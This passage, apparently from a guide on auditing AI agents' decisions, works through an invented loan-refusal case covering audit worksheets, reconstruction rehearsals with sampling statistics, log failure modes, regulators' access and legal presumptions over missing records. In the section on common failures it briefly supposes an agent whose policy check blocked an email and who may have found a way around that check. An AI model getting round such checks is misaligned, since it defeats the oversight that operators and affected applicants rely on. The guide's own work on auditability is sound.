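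Agreeing on questions in advance is good practice, but the investigators also need enough evidence to answer them. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor must normally turn down work if the client's restrictions would prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion.

### Three audits of the constructed loan

The auditor fills in this worksheet before opening the decision record. In these three versions of an invented loan example, C-12 version 3 defines income as all pay after tax, averaged over the previous three months.

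| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Complaint | "The agent should not have refused my loan" |
| Claim | The refusal of application 88213 complied with C-12, if the income tool's reply was accurate |
| Policy and version | C-12 version 3, with its definitions and the waivers in force on 6 March 2026; mandate M-7 |
| Actions and period | One refusal on 6 March 2026, with every lookup behind it |
| Records and writers | Decision record (harness); policy store (credit committee's staff); income log (supplier); status history (loan system) |
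| Decision rule | Supported if the records show that repayments exceeded the cap, no waiver applied and M-7 covered the refusal; contradicted if they show that any of these is false; otherwise undecidable |
| Out of reach | Whether the reported income was true; whether the ratio was what led the model to refuse |

The findings depend on which records survive.

| What the auditor has | Finding | Record that settled it, or would have |
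|---|---|---|
| The full record | Supported | The texts of C-12 and the tool definition, confirmed by the supplier's log |
| Everything except the policy version: the record says only "C-12", and the lender has overwritten the old text | Undecidable | The text of version 3, or its hash and a surviving copy |
| Everything except the tool definition | Undecidable | The supplier's definition of "income" on 6 March 2026 |

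With the full record, the auditor confirms that repayments were 42.4% of income, above the 40% cap. The tool's definition of income matches the rule's, and the supplier's log contains one reply, with the same figure. If the applicant then produces payslips showing a higher income, the lender has to investigate a separate complaint about the supplier's data.

Without the policy version, the auditor has no cap to compare with the 42.4%, and cannot use version 5 instead. Before reporting "undecidable", the auditor should check whether the missing text could change the result. Suppose the credit committee's minutes show that the cap had never been above 41% and that the definition of income had not changed. The refusal would then comply with every version that could have applied, so the auditor could support the claim without the text.

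Some of the uncertainty caused by the missing tool definition does not affect the audit's conclusion. If 2,450 euros was pay before tax, the applicant's pay after tax was even lower, and the refusal was still correct. But the tool might have left out overtime or a second job, which this version of C-12 counts, and an income of 2,600 euros would have brought the applicant within the cap.

Payslips from all the applicant's jobs may help here. If they show average pay below 2,600 euros, the refusal complied whatever the field meant. If they show more, either the lender misread the figure or the supplier got it wrong. The auditor couldn't tell which, but the lender would have good reason to reconsider the application.

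A broader claim, such as "every refusal in March complied with C-12", would need much more evidence. One proven exception would disprove it. To support it, the auditor would need to account for every refusal. If even three decisions in the loan system had no matching record, the auditor couldn't do that until someone found out what they were.

### Rehearsing a reconstruction

An operator can test whether its records are good enough before anyone complains by picking old decisions at random and asking someone outside the team to reconstruct them. Auditors' own files must meet a similar test under ISAE 3000 and the US rule AS 1215.

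The lender should sample decisions from the loan system's list, because a sample from the record store would miss any decision that has no record. The reader should know consumer lending and have only what an auditor would get, and may not phone the team that runs the agent. For each decision, the reader writes down what the agent decided, under which rules, on what information and by whose authority. If the rule is a fixed formula, the reader also recalculates the result.

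The lender has to define failure in advance. A sensible definition is that the reader can't answer one of the four questions within an agreed time, or that a second reader working separately gets a different answer. The second reader is there to catch confident but wrong answers.

Suppose the lender draws 60 decisions and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. For a rate of 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A higher rate would make a clean result less likely, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5% (the exact limit is 4.9%). For *n* draws without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which here gives 3/60 = 5%.

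That is modest assurance for a lender that makes 200,000 decisions a year, because 5% of them would be 10,000. One failure in the 60 draws would raise the limit to about 7.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 draws without a failure. Random draws may also miss rare cases, such as decisions made under a waiver, so the lender should sample these separately.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the same 3/*n* rule and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the events. In a rehearsal, a lenient reader could pass poor records. The lender can check by including a few copies of records with a tool definition removed or a rule version swapped. If the reader doesn't notice the changes, a count of zero failures means little. In the Hearsay study, a panel of people missed most of the altered records.

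### Common failures and how they show

*Auditable Agents* describes several ways a log can look complete and still be inadequate. A log can list every database call but omit the queries and the replies. Another might show that an agent looked up customer records and then sent an email, but omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent had changed the content and that a person had approved the second attempt. A reader of that second log couldn't tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the check.

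| Failure | How it shows in a reconstruction |
|---|---|
| The text of a rule is gone | The reader asks for "C-12 v3" and gets the current version or nothing |
| A field has no definition | Two readers interpret "income" differently and calculate different ratios |
| The log omits arguments or replies | The reader can see that a lookup happened but not what it returned |
| Retries or blocked attempts are missing | The supplier's log has more calls than the decision record |
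| An approval has no named approver | The record says "approved", but the authorization server has no matching entry |
| The chain of responsibility breaks | The reader gets as far as "agent" or the name of a tool, with no person or organisation behind it |
| The links between items are missing | The reader has to match a tool reply to an application by its time |
| The decision has no record | The loan system lists a decision number that the record store lacks |
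| A key or schema is lost | The file won't decrypt, or opens as codes that nobody can explain |

Most of these are faults in the record's design, so if one record has a problem, many others usually have it too. If the reader finds an undefined field, the lender should search for every decision recorded in that format before sampling more cases.

### What different readers need

Internal auditors can get at records quickly, while staff still remember the system and suppliers still have their logs. But *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in US government agencies, warns that in-house auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. Internal auditors therefore need a reporting line that bypasses the agent's team and access to records that the team didn't write. The paper suggests adding outside review by bodies such as the Government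 Accountability Office, which would need more technical staff.

Regulators often ask about a whole system, so they need many records in a consistent format, with totals they can check. The European Commission's *Article 74*, a page on the AI Act's enforcement rules, explains that authorities can obtain documentation and, under specific conditions, source code. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, they have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data as far as their tasks require, but can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

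Article 21 of the *EU AI Act* lets an authority request a high-risk system's automatic logs, but only those the provider controls, which may not include the income supplier's. For credit systems, both this article and the duty to keep those logs apply only from December 2027.

People affected by a decision need an explanation they can contest, but they usually can't check it against the logs. A lender can partly make up for this by giving them the decision number, the text of the rule that applied and the figures used. An applicant who sees "income: 2,450 euros a month after tax" can compare it with their payslips, which "insufficient income" wouldn't allow.

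A court needs to know that a record is authentic and who kept it, and may need an expert to explain it. The court also has to decide the case even if the auditor's finding is "undecidable".

### Who should bear the doubt

If the records don't settle a dispute, either the operator or the person affected will lose because of the gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* leaves open which of them should lose, and whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation.

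A missing entry is sometimes good evidence that something didn't happen. The UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]* (2023), a US legal guide, explains that the lack of an entry in a business record can help prove this if the record would regularly include such an event. In *United States v. Robinson* (1976), a bank robbery case, the Second Circuit accepted that prosecutors could use the lack of any record of a check to show that a witness had not received one that day.

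How much an absence proves depends on how complete the record is. *Missing data as data* gives a statistical example: if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is much stronger evidence than if 10% do. Similarly, if a harness log often loses entries, a blank in it proves very little.

If a missing entry proves nothing either way, there is a strong case for resolving the doubt against the operator, here the lender. The lender designed the record, decided how long to keep it and could have paid for a second writer, while the applicant could do none of this. If the doubt were always resolved against applicants, lenders could benefit from keeping poor records.

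English criminal law shows the risk of trusting computer evidence by default. Courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, which an outsider may have no way to get. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on evidence from the Post Office's faulty Horizon system, according to the Law Gazette. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption.

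Under the European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a court presumes that a product was defective if the claimant has a plausible case and the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive covers software, but only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It applies only to harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it doesn't cover a refused loan.

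This presumption also has a weakness, because defendants have to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". On a plain reading, a company that deleted its logs before the claim might have nothing to disclose and so avoid the presumption. A separate presumption may still help a claimant whose case is likely to be true but excessively difficult to prove.

Treating every gap as a violation would produce false findings in cases like state D, where a storage move destroyed the log. Other records are missing because data protection law required the operator to delete them. Treating these gaps as violations would also encourage operators to keep personal data for too long or to fill in gaps afterward.

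A fairer approach is to separate the finding from its consequences. The auditor reports that the claim can't be decided and whether the operator should still have had the missing record. If the hypothetical lender lost version 3 of C-12 during its own retention period, it shouldn't tell the applicant that the refusal was correct. It should pay for an employee to reconsider the application, using the reading of the old rule that most favors the applicant among those the evidence allows. If the applicant complained only after the lender had deleted the record on schedule, the lender would not be at fault for the missing record, and the applicant would need their own evidence.
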